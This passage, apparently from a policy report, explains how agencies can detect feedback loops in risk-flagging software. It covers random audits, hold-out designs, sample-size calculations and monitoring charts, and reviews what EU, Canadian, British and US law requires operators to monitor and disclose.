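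Random audits also let researchers study who gets audited and why. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns for 2014, along with 780,000 ordinary audits and nearly 72,000 random ones from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They used two methods, one likely to understate the racial gap in audit rates and one likely to overstate it, and checked both against voter records from North Carolina. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

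In their main breakdown, about 70% of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Ordinary audits have selective labels, so they couldn't show whether Black claimants owed more. The random audits filled that gap. At every level of underreported tax, Black claimants had a higher audit rate than others. Elzayn and colleagues then calculated whom the IRS would have audited if it had known exactly how much each claimant underreported and started with the largest amounts:

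| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest underreporting first | 0.74% | 1.63% |

They trace much of the disparity to what the IRS was looking for. Its main programme for EITC audits targets wrongly claimed credits, such as a credit for a child who lives elsewhere. The largest underreporting came from people who hid business income, and most of them weren't Black. Targeting all underreported tax would find more money and reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black, but each audit would cost more.

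*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) makes a similar comparison by income. In the random audits, the rate at which people understated their tax rose steadily with income. Yet in 2014 the lowest earners were audited at a higher rate than any other income group except people earning nearly $1 million.

Random audits have drawbacks too. Examiners can miss well-hidden income, especially among the rich. Many honest people also have to go through an audit, and Henderson and colleagues cite research finding that this can make them less compliant afterwards.

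### Mixing random and targeted audits

An agency can reduce that burden by using the same audits to catch problems and to estimate how common they are. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested several ways of doing this on the random audits from 2006 to 2014. They used each method to select 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 and then estimate the average underreporting across the pool.

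| Way of choosing | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

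The spread is the standard deviation across 20 repeated runs. "Almost nothing" means less than $200.

Henderson and colleagues invented adaptive bin sampling, which sorts tax returns into bins by predicted underreporting. It draws most often from the bins with the highest predictions but gives every return some known chance of selection. Dividing each result by that chance corrects the estimate, as with the police records from rarely visited areas. Audits chosen this way found almost as much money as audits chosen by prediction alone, without the 16% error.

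This method's estimates are noisy, and a single one could easily be 30% too high or too low. Another setting gave up $1 million over the whole period and cut the spread of the estimates to 24.5%. A noisy estimate is still better than a biased one for detecting a feedback loop, because noise averages out over several years and a bias caused by the software's own choices may not.

The results may overstate how well the method that always picks the highest predictions works. It chose from a pool that the IRS had drawn at random, and it could audit about 6% of that pool, whereas the IRS audits around 0.5% of all returns. Henderson and colleagues warn that the method might not explore enough in a larger population.

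### The IRS programme in 2026

The number of random audits was already falling in 2022, and Henderson and colleagues noted pressure to cut it further. *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*, a tax economist's testimony to Congress (Holtzblatt, 2026), reports that the IRS then lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% from fiscal year 2024 to 2025. The agency's research and analytics unit also lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to a government audit covered by The Washington Times (2026).

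These figures cover staff and audits in general, so they don't show how many random audits the IRS still does. Fewer random audits would make both the tax-gap estimates and the scoring model less reliable.

The results also take years to appear. By mid-April 2026, 25 million people had claimed a new deduction for overtime pay, far more than Holtzblatt's research centre had expected. She says the deduction will expire at the end of 2028, before Congress has reliable data on how many of those claims were wrong.

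### How many files to open

A small random audit can be falsely reassuring. Take the agency with 10,000 cases, which left 9,019 unflagged. Suppose staff open 300 of those at random and find no problems. If a share p of the unflagged cases had problems, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of finding no problems falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the audit rules out a rate much above 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of 9,019 is about 90 missed cases, as many as the flags caught, so the agency's recall could still be as low as 50%. The 1% limit also follows from a quick rule that if n checks find no problems, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n.

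In that example, only ten unflagged cases had problems, and an audit of 300 would miss all ten about 71% of the time. To lower the upper limit to 20 cases, staff would have to open roughly 1,300 unflagged files, more than the 981 flagged cases they examine in a year, and find no problems.

Choosing riskier files more often helps, as it does when Pinterest samples content. Suppose eight of the ten missed problems are among the 1,000 unflagged cases with the highest scores. If staff check 200 files from that group and 100 from the other 8,019, they will find 1.6 problems on average, compared with 0.3 if they choose all 300 at random. But if they find nothing in the 100 low-scoring files, there could still be up to about 240 problems among the low-scoring cases. An agency worried about problems its software can't detect shouldn't use the software's scores to choose nearly all of its audits.

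Audit results also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, considers a bank that lets software approve or block some payments without human review. The bank may not discover fraud until weeks later, so its latest audits have no results yet. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's error rate unless someone assumes a limit on how fast the rate can change. Without such a limit, the bank's records so far would look the same whether all of today's approvals were sound or all were fraudulent.

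The assumption can be a simple allowance:

limit on today's error rate = limit from past audits + monthly allowance × average age of the audits in months

If past audits, which are six months old on average, put the error rate below 1%, and the bank allows for a rise of 0.1 percentage points a month, today's limit is 1.6%. The bank has to choose the allowance by judgement, before it sees the audit results.

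Audits also use the staff time that automation is meant to save. In Deng's simulation on one set of payment data, which assumed no drift, the software could handle 84% of cases alone, but staff still had to review 24% of all cases once audits were included. A bank that runs too few audits has to wait longer before it can automate, while running too many cancels the time saved.

### Withholding flags on purpose

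Random audits show what the software missed, but measuring the effect of the flags requires comparable cases without them.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the software scores cases but staff see nothing | Accuracy before anyone reacts to the flags | A delay before the flags can help anyone |
| Hold-out group: chance decides which flags to hide | The effect of flags at every level of risk, and the risk without them | Some high-risk cases go without a flag |
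| Randomising near the threshold: chance decides only for borderline scores | The effect of flags on borderline cases | Some borderline cases go without a flag |

Silent running is the easiest method to arrange, and the Saudi sepsis trial began this way. The results of a silent run apply only to the period before launch. A hospital can later run a new model silently beside the old one, but staff will already be responding to the old model's flags. If those responses prevent harm, the new model's flags for the same patients will look like false alarms.

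A hold-out group provides a comparison for as long as it lasts. The chance of being held out can differ between cases. A hospital might show the flag for 90% of high-risk patients and hide it for 10%, then count each hidden case more heavily. But every kind of case needs some chance of having the flag shown and some chance of having it hidden, or there will be nothing to compare.

A compromise is to randomise flags only near the threshold. If the threshold is 70, flags could be assigned at random among cases scoring between 65 and 75. The total number of flags stays about the same, and the choice of threshold was most arbitrary for these borderline cases. Like regression discontinuity, this design reveals little about cases far from the threshold, but it doesn't rely on assumptions about how risk changes with the score.

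The ethical objection, as with any randomised trial, is that showing a hidden flag might have saved someone. One reply is that nobody knows before the trial whether the flags help, and the Saudi sepsis alerts had mixed results. Where staff can't reach every flagged case anyway, leaving some out at random is no less fair than leaving out those that arrive at busy times. Staff can also still be allowed to act on anything they notice themselves.

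These replies are weaker once a trial has shown that the flags help. Keeping a permanent hold-out group then exposes some patients to a known risk so that the model stays accurate for later ones. This is very hard to justify for a hospital alert that prevents deaths. A small hold-out group of borderline cases is easier to defend, particularly if the hospital sets a rule in advance for stopping when the difference in outcomes becomes clear.

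In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) take the stricter view that machine learning may be inappropriate in settings where flags might have subtle effects and testing for them would be too costly or unethical, unless some other method can detect those effects. This standard would rule out many current systems. Their argument also leaves out the risks of the alternative, since staff working without software have biases that are at least as hard to measure.

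### Testing whether a flag changes the outcome

Gower-Winter and Krempl work out how many cases such a test needs. In their method, a coin toss decides whether each case gets a positive or a negative prediction, whatever its features. Researchers then compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups. If the rates are a and b, the number of cases needed in each group is about

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

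The figure 3.841 comes from the chi-squared test at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 10% of unflagged patients deteriorate and 8% of flagged ones do. Then a + b is 0.18 and a − b is 0.02, so

N = 3.841 × (0.36 − 0.0324) ÷ 0.0008 ≈ 1,573

With 1,573 patients in each group, the expected difference only just reaches significance. Chance will make the observed difference smaller than that about half the time, and the test will then miss a real effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detection, which takes about twice as many patients.

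| Outcome rate without and with a flag | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 213 | about 440 |
| 10% and 8% | 1,573 | about 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | 6,605 | about 13,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. An agency that hides 5% of its 981 flags a year adds 49 cases a year to its hold-out group, so it would need about 32 years to reach 1,573. An agency can therefore comply with a hold-out policy without ever collecting enough cases to detect the difference.

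The researchers tried their test on data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items in random positions. Position made a tiny difference to clicks in the men's data and no clear difference in the women's. Even with samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect in the men's data only 52% of the time.

Finding no difference doesn't prove that flags have no effect. If a flag cuts the risk from 10% to 8% for half the patients and raises it from 10% to 12% for the other half, the average stays at 10%. The test also requires complete and correct outcome data, so researchers have to wait for late results.

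### Testing whether flags change which cases arrive

Flags may also change who turns up later, for example if people learn to avoid being flagged. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this called CheckerBoard detection.

To test whether claimants respond to flags, a council could have its fraud-checking software flag every expense claim above £500 one month and every claim below £500 the next, whatever the real risk, and keep alternating. At the end of each month, analysts would work out whether large claims had become more or less common during that month. If claimants do respond, large claims will become rarer in the months when the software flags them and recover in the other months. Inflation might also make large claims more common, but that trend wouldn't reverse whenever the council switched the rule.

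Ordinary drift detectors can't make that distinction. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two popular ones in simulations. The first monitors the incoming data, and it often detected the change but couldn't identify the cause. The second monitors for rising error, and it failed in every case because the simulated feedback loops made the model look more accurate. An operator who relies on error alarms could miss a reinforcing loop for the same reason.

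CheckerBoard detection isn't ready for most real queues. Nobody has tried it outside simulations, and it failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. In simulations with no feedback, it raised a false alarm up to 20% of the time. If the false alarm rate were 10%, a team that ran the test every quarter would have about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm each year. The test also works poorly once people have fully adapted to the model, because the mix of cases has stopped changing.

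The main obstacle is that staff must deliberately mishandle some cases. A council could perhaps do this with small expense claims, but a hospital couldn't flag healthy patients and ignore sick ones for a month. A milder version would alternate something harmless, such as which of two equally risky groups staff check first.

### Charts that allow for staff reactions

Feng and colleagues use a less disruptive method, adapted from a chart that factories use to catch faulty production. Suppose a hospital wants at least 30% of flagged patients to be people who would return without an appointment. For each flagged patient who gets no appointment, the chart goes up by 0.3 if the patient stays well and down by 0.7 if the patient returns. At a true rate of 30%, these changes cancel out on average. If the rate drops to 20%, the chart climbs by about 0.1 per patient, and an alarm goes off when the climb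 passes a set limit.

This is fair only if the patients without appointments resemble the rest. The hospital can assign appointments at random, with known probabilities, and weight the results accordingly. Otherwise it has to estimate those probabilities from past decisions and assume, as G-computation does, that its records are complete. No one can check that assumption from the records alone.

Feng and colleagues simulated three things that a hospital could watch:

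| What the chart tracks | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of positive and negative predictions | Easy to explain | Slow, and can miss a problem in one group |
| The same, for each group of patients | Can catch a problem in a known group | Needs more data, and someone has to choose the right groups |
| Whether predicted risks are more extreme than actual ones | Usually had the best chance of detecting a problem | Hard to interpret, and may go off because the model was never well calibrated |

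They compared these with a naive chart that ignored the effect of appointments. The naive chart was fastest when the model got worse for everyone, but only because its precision had already dropped when staff began to act on the flags. It was among the slowest in other simulations.

Randomising appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients who got an appointment, because more patients of every kind then got one, but it slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable, in their example, to use the third kind of chart without randomising. That is cheaper and avoids withholding care, but the result depends on the assumption about complete records, so a hospital should test that assumption against a small randomised group if it can.

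### Testing the staff

None of these methods measures how carefully people look at a case once it reaches them. Some airport X-ray machines test this by inserting a picture of a gun or knife into the image of a real bag and recording whether the screener notices. Whoever runs the test knows the right answer, which is rarely known for real bags.

A visa office could do the same by planting 200 applications, each with a known forgery, and randomly marking half of them red and half green. If officers caught 90 of the 100 red forgeries and 60 of the 100 green ones, the colour would have changed the share they caught by about 30 percentage points, give or take 11. An analysis of real applications could not separate this effect as cleanly from differences between the applicants.

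Planted cases take staff time, and officers may learn to recognise them. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so planted cases can also make staff more alert than usual. Managers must intercept each planted case before anyone acts on it, particularly at a child-protection agency, where it could send an investigator to a family's home. They must also remove planted cases from the records before engineers retrain the software.

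### Outcomes that somebody else records

Planted cases measure how well staff search but can't show whether anyone is safer. Measuring safety requires outcome data from outside the organisation, like the hospital records in the Colorado child-protection trial. Fire services, coroners and insurers also record harm without knowing what score an agency gave someone.

Linking such records raises privacy problems, and some people's records can't be matched. When Elzayn and colleagues needed data on race, Treasury economists matched tax returns to North Carolina voter records separately from the main analysis and passed on only anonymous results. They found a unique match for 47% of records. If the unmatched people differ from the rest, the comparison can mislead, so analysts should check who is missing.

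### A monitoring plan for one queue

Suppose a city gets 10,000 complaints a year from tenants about dangerous gas and electrical faults. Staff check the photographs in each file, but software selects the homes that inspectors visit. It flags 981 homes, where inspectors find 90 dangerous faults, which landlords must repair. Engineers retrain the software every year on the faults that inspectors record. Anyone who smells gas can still call the emergency line, whatever score the software gave them.

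| Indicator | When to read it |
|---|---|
| Flags and recorded faults in each district, by model version | Monthly |
| Waiting time for unflagged complaints | Weekly |
| Faults found in random visits to 25 unflagged homes a month | Yearly |
| Emergencies among 600 borderline homes a year, half of them flagged by chance | Every two years |
| Faults that staff spot in 200 planted files a year, half of them marked with a flag | Every six months |
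| Fires and gas emergencies in the fire service's records, for this city and a similar one without the software | Yearly |

The borderline comparison will be useful only if flags have a large effect. If 10% of the unflagged half have an emergency within a year, two years of data would probably be enough to detect a fall to 5% in the flagged half. Reliably detecting a fall to 8% would take more than ten years.

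No single indicator can identify the cause of a change, but some combinations are fairly distinctive:

| Likely cause | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing loop | Flags and recorded faults move towards the same districts each year, but emergencies there don't rise, and random visits keep finding faults elsewhere |
| Self-cancelling loop | Flagged homes in the borderline group have fewer emergencies than unflagged ones. After retraining, similar homes get lower scores and their emergencies increase |
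| Displaced attention | Unflagged complaints wait longer, staff miss more faults in unflagged planted files, and emergencies rise mainly in unflagged homes |
| Ordinary drift | Emergencies change in both cities and in both halves of the borderline group, as they might in a cold winter |

Suppose that in the second year the eastern district's share of the flags rises from 400 to 550, and its share of the 90 recorded faults rises from 40 to 55. Precision there is still 10%, which suggests that the software is following a real increase, but the fire service records no more emergencies there than before. Random visits to unflagged homes find three faults among 200 homes in the west and none among 100 in the east.

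Three faults in 300 visits suggest that about 90 unflagged homes are dangerous, but the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 260. If it is 90, the software's recall is around 50%, not the 100% that the inspection files imply. The evidence points towards a reinforcing loop but doesn't prove one. Even if missed faults were spread evenly, there would be a 30% chance of finding all three in the west. The city should postpone retraining and make another 300 random visits there, about a third as many as flags prompt in a year.

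## What the law requires operators to watch and disclose

Few laws would require that city to make the extra visits. The main rules in the EU, Canada, Britain and the United States require some evidence that a score is accurate, but much less evidence of what a flag changes, such as which cases staff examine or whether anyone is safer as a result.

### The EU's clause on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is unusual in that it mentions feedback loops by name. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include parts of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as border control and access to public benefits. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer".

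Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their providers must eliminate or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must mitigate any such feedback loops. Providers of all high-risk systems must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

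The words "continue to learn" exclude fixed systems, but a fixed alert can still determine which cases staff examine and so distort the records managers use to judge it. Simpler software may not count as AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the Act doesn't cover every automated decision-making system, only those that infer how to generate their outputs. Britain's visa streaming tool, which added up scores in an Access database, might not have been covered by a law like this.

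The clause also fits reinforcing loops better than self-cancelling ones. When a hospital alert is right and staff save the patient, a correct output distorts the training data, so a provider could argue that the clause doesn't apply.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A reinforcing loop may not visibly disrupt performance, because it makes the model look more accurate.

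### A model retrained once a year

Suppose a company sells software that selects welfare claims for review. Every January it releases a new version, trained on the previous year's investigations, which stays fixed until the next release. On a narrow reading of Article 15(4), no version continues to learn after its release, but on a broader reading the product learns from its own use through the annual updates. The broader reading suits the clause's purpose better, since an annual update can perpetuate a feedback loop just as a nightly one can, but the text doesn't settle the question.

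Article 10 of the Act partly fills this gap. It requires providers to examine their training data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The requirement covers any high-risk system trained on data, including the welfare software. But the data can't show what investigators would have found in files they never opened, and the article doesn't require random audits.

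A new version may also count as a "substantial modification", in which case the provider must assess the system again unless it planned for the change in the first assessment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties. A council that retrained the welfare software on its own investigations might therefore take on many duties it did not expect.

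*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new article specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs, but it creates no obligation to look for such bias.

### Software that only ranks a queue

The Home Office defended its streaming tool by saying that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. The AI Act leaves some room for that argument. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a later assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, the law firm Freshfields notes, but they must document their reasons and register the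 systems.

This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which broadly means evaluating them automatically using their personal data. An AI system that ranked visa applicants by nationality, age and travel history would therefore be high-risk even if an officer decided every case. LexBlog quotes the draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Some kinds of ranking are themselves listed as high-risk uses, including setting priorities for emergency responders, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss.

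The Act's list of high-risk policing uses mostly concerns assessments of individuals, whereas PredPol's method ranked places, shown as boxes on a map. The best-known mathematical model of runaway feedback describes this kind of system, which would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

### Watching a system in use

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, once a high-risk system is on the market, its provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers have a narrower duty to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", and must suspend it and report the problem if they have reason to think it presents a risk, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

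A deployer's checks therefore depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a welfare tool mention only precision, an agency could follow them by tracking precision alone, which can rise while the software gets worse.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is too short to capture many of the outcomes that matter. Colorado's child-protection score predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and in Wisconsin a year group's results took five years to reach the dropout model. The logs may also omit whether anyone saw a flag and what they did about it.

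Another article requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This comes closer to addressing how a flag affects staff, but nobody has to measure the tendency to over-rely, for instance by planting test cases.

Both monitoring duties also exclude the "sensitive operational data" of police, which could include the patrol records that outsiders would need to detect a feedback loop.

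The Act requires providers to measure the accuracy of the score, but it probably doesn't require anyone to measure the effect of the flag. The Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could narrow that gap by including questions about how staff respond to flags and what happens to unflagged cases. But the 2026 amendments made the template voluntary to give providers more flexibility.

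### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The Act bans some uses outright. Article 5(1)(d), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page, forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

"Solely" makes the ban narrow. A system that combined a profile with verified facts about someone's conduct might be classed as high-risk instead of banned, and a forecast about places doesn't assess a person. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans.

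### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The July 2026 amendments delayed them by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products:

| System | High-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as sorting visa applications | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as software that sorts medical scans | From 2 August 2028 |
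| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older system | Only after a significant change to its design |

"Older" means the system was on the market or in use before the duties began. The last row matters for annual retraining. If fitting the same model to new data doesn't count as a significant design change, a private operator could keep retraining an older system indefinitely without coming under these duties. If it does count, the next update brings the system under the full rules, which gives the operator a reason to delay updates that might be useful.

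### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law for online services, already applies. It requires all but small companies to report at least once a year on how they use automation to moderate content, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by language, which can reveal a classifier that works well in German but badly in Maltese. When a platform removes a post, it must tell the author whether software was involved.

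The Act doesn't define accuracy. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If only 50 of the wronged users appeal and the platform restores 40 posts, an error rate based on successful appeals is 4%, although the true rate is 15%. Neither figure includes posts the software missed. Meta's prevalence estimates do, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish such estimates.

The reports also don't have to show what people write after a deletion. The largest platforms must assess "systemic risks" every year, including how their moderation systems affect those risks, and pay for an independent audit. A platform could use a regression discontinuity study in its assessment, but it could also rely on weaker evidence.

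The Act's data access rules may be more useful for measuring effects. They let approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. This gives outsiders a legal way to do the kind of study that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with a co-author at Meta.

### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada released its public register of government AI systems in November 2025. Das and colleagues found that many of these systems help staff set priorities or flag unusual cases. They concluded that such systems "decide what deserves attention" even when a person makes the final decision.

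Their clearest example is Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The register contains almost nothing about how officers use the flags, so a reader can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or must search the traveller. If searches are mandatory, flags strongly affect what officers find and record.

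Another entry describes a tool that looks for employment insurance cases where recalculating the claim would change nothing. Staff could use such a tool to decide which cases to skip. If they never recalculate any of those claims, the tool's mistakes won't show up in the agency's files.

The register also has gaps. It includes only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government, and it doesn't name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used to process visa applications.

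A separate government directive requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them, and to monitor outcomes on a schedule. The monitoring duty could support a study of flags, but it doesn't require departments to compare flagged cases with similar unflagged ones. Compliance is also hard to check. Das and colleagues cite research that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

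### Britain's transparency records

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard includes much of what the Canadian register omits. Its form covers how a tool fits into a decision, what information staff receive, how they review the tool's output and what training they need. In 2024 the government made these records compulsory for central departments through policy rather than an Act of Parliament, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

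These answers would help a reader work out whether a feedback loop is possible, but not whether one exists, because a department can complete the form by describing its process. It might truthfully write that an officer reviews every flag, without reporting that officers almost never disagree with one. The form also asks about the model's performance, but a department can answer without comparing flagged cases with similar unflagged ones.

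A record for the Liverpool visa office could accurately describe both grades of staff and how cases pass between them, yet omit that junior officers got no feedback on the cases they sent up. The record would be much more informative if it also included how often staff overrule a flag and how many problems turn up in a random sample of unflagged cases.

### Scan-sorting software in the United States

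American law treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for radiology triage software in 2018, when it authorised a product from Viz.ai that looks for signs of stroke. Companies that make software in this category must report measures of its accuracy and show that it triages effectively, for example by showing that specialists review prioritised images sooner.

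This rule goes further than the EU's because it requires evidence of how the flag affects time to review. But companies produce that evidence before the product goes on sale, and the rule doesn't require them to show how much longer unflagged scans will wait. A company could show that its software greatly speeds up review of suspected brain bleeds without measuring the delay for a patient whose bleed the software missed.

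Later updates normally need new clearance if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the company describes future changes and how it will test them. For example, a company might get approval to retrain its model every year as long as recall stays above 90% on a set of test scans.

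This works fairly well for scans, because a radiologist eventually reads them all. For a deterioration alert, a worse model might pass a similar test if the test patients came from wards that already used the alert. Some alerts are not subject to device rules, because US law exempts certain software that doesn't analyse images and that lets clinicians review the basis for its advice.

After a device is released, its manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. A long wait for an unflagged scan is unlikely to prompt a report, because the software appears to have worked normally. The FDA can order further studies of some devices, but it doesn't routinely require hospitals or manufacturers to compare patients' outcomes with and without the flags.

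### The case against heavier duties

Compliance is already expensive. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. An agency that bore the upper figure alone would pay about €41 per flag in the first year if it had 981 flags, and about €800 per flag if it had 50. The European Union justified the 2026 delay partly by saying that late technical standards would have raised costs significantly. Requiring trials would add to those costs, and some small agencies might give up useful software to avoid them.

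Many of these trials would also be too small to be informative. An agency that hid only 49 flags a year would almost certainly find no clear effect, and readers of its report could mistake that for evidence that the flags were harmless or useless.

A law requiring every hospital to keep a permanent hold-out group would also raise an ethical objection, because it would force some hospitals to withhold an alert already known to prevent deaths.

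These are good reasons not to require a trial from every user, but they don't apply equally to other methods. Logging who saw a flag and what they did withholds nothing from anyone. Random audits give some unflagged people more attention, which can be a burden when the audit is a tax examination or a visit from a child-protection investigator. Regression discontinuity requires no change in how staff treat anyone.

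When a trial is justified, the provider is often better placed to run it than any single user. If about 65 agencies each had 981 flags a year and hid 5% of them, together they would have about 3,200 hidden cases, enough to detect a fall in harm from 10% to 8%. The EU already requires providers to collect performance data, some of it from deployers, so requiring them to pool results would extend an existing duty. The agencies would need to respond to flags in similar ways or report their results separately, because an average could conceal an agency where the flags do harm.
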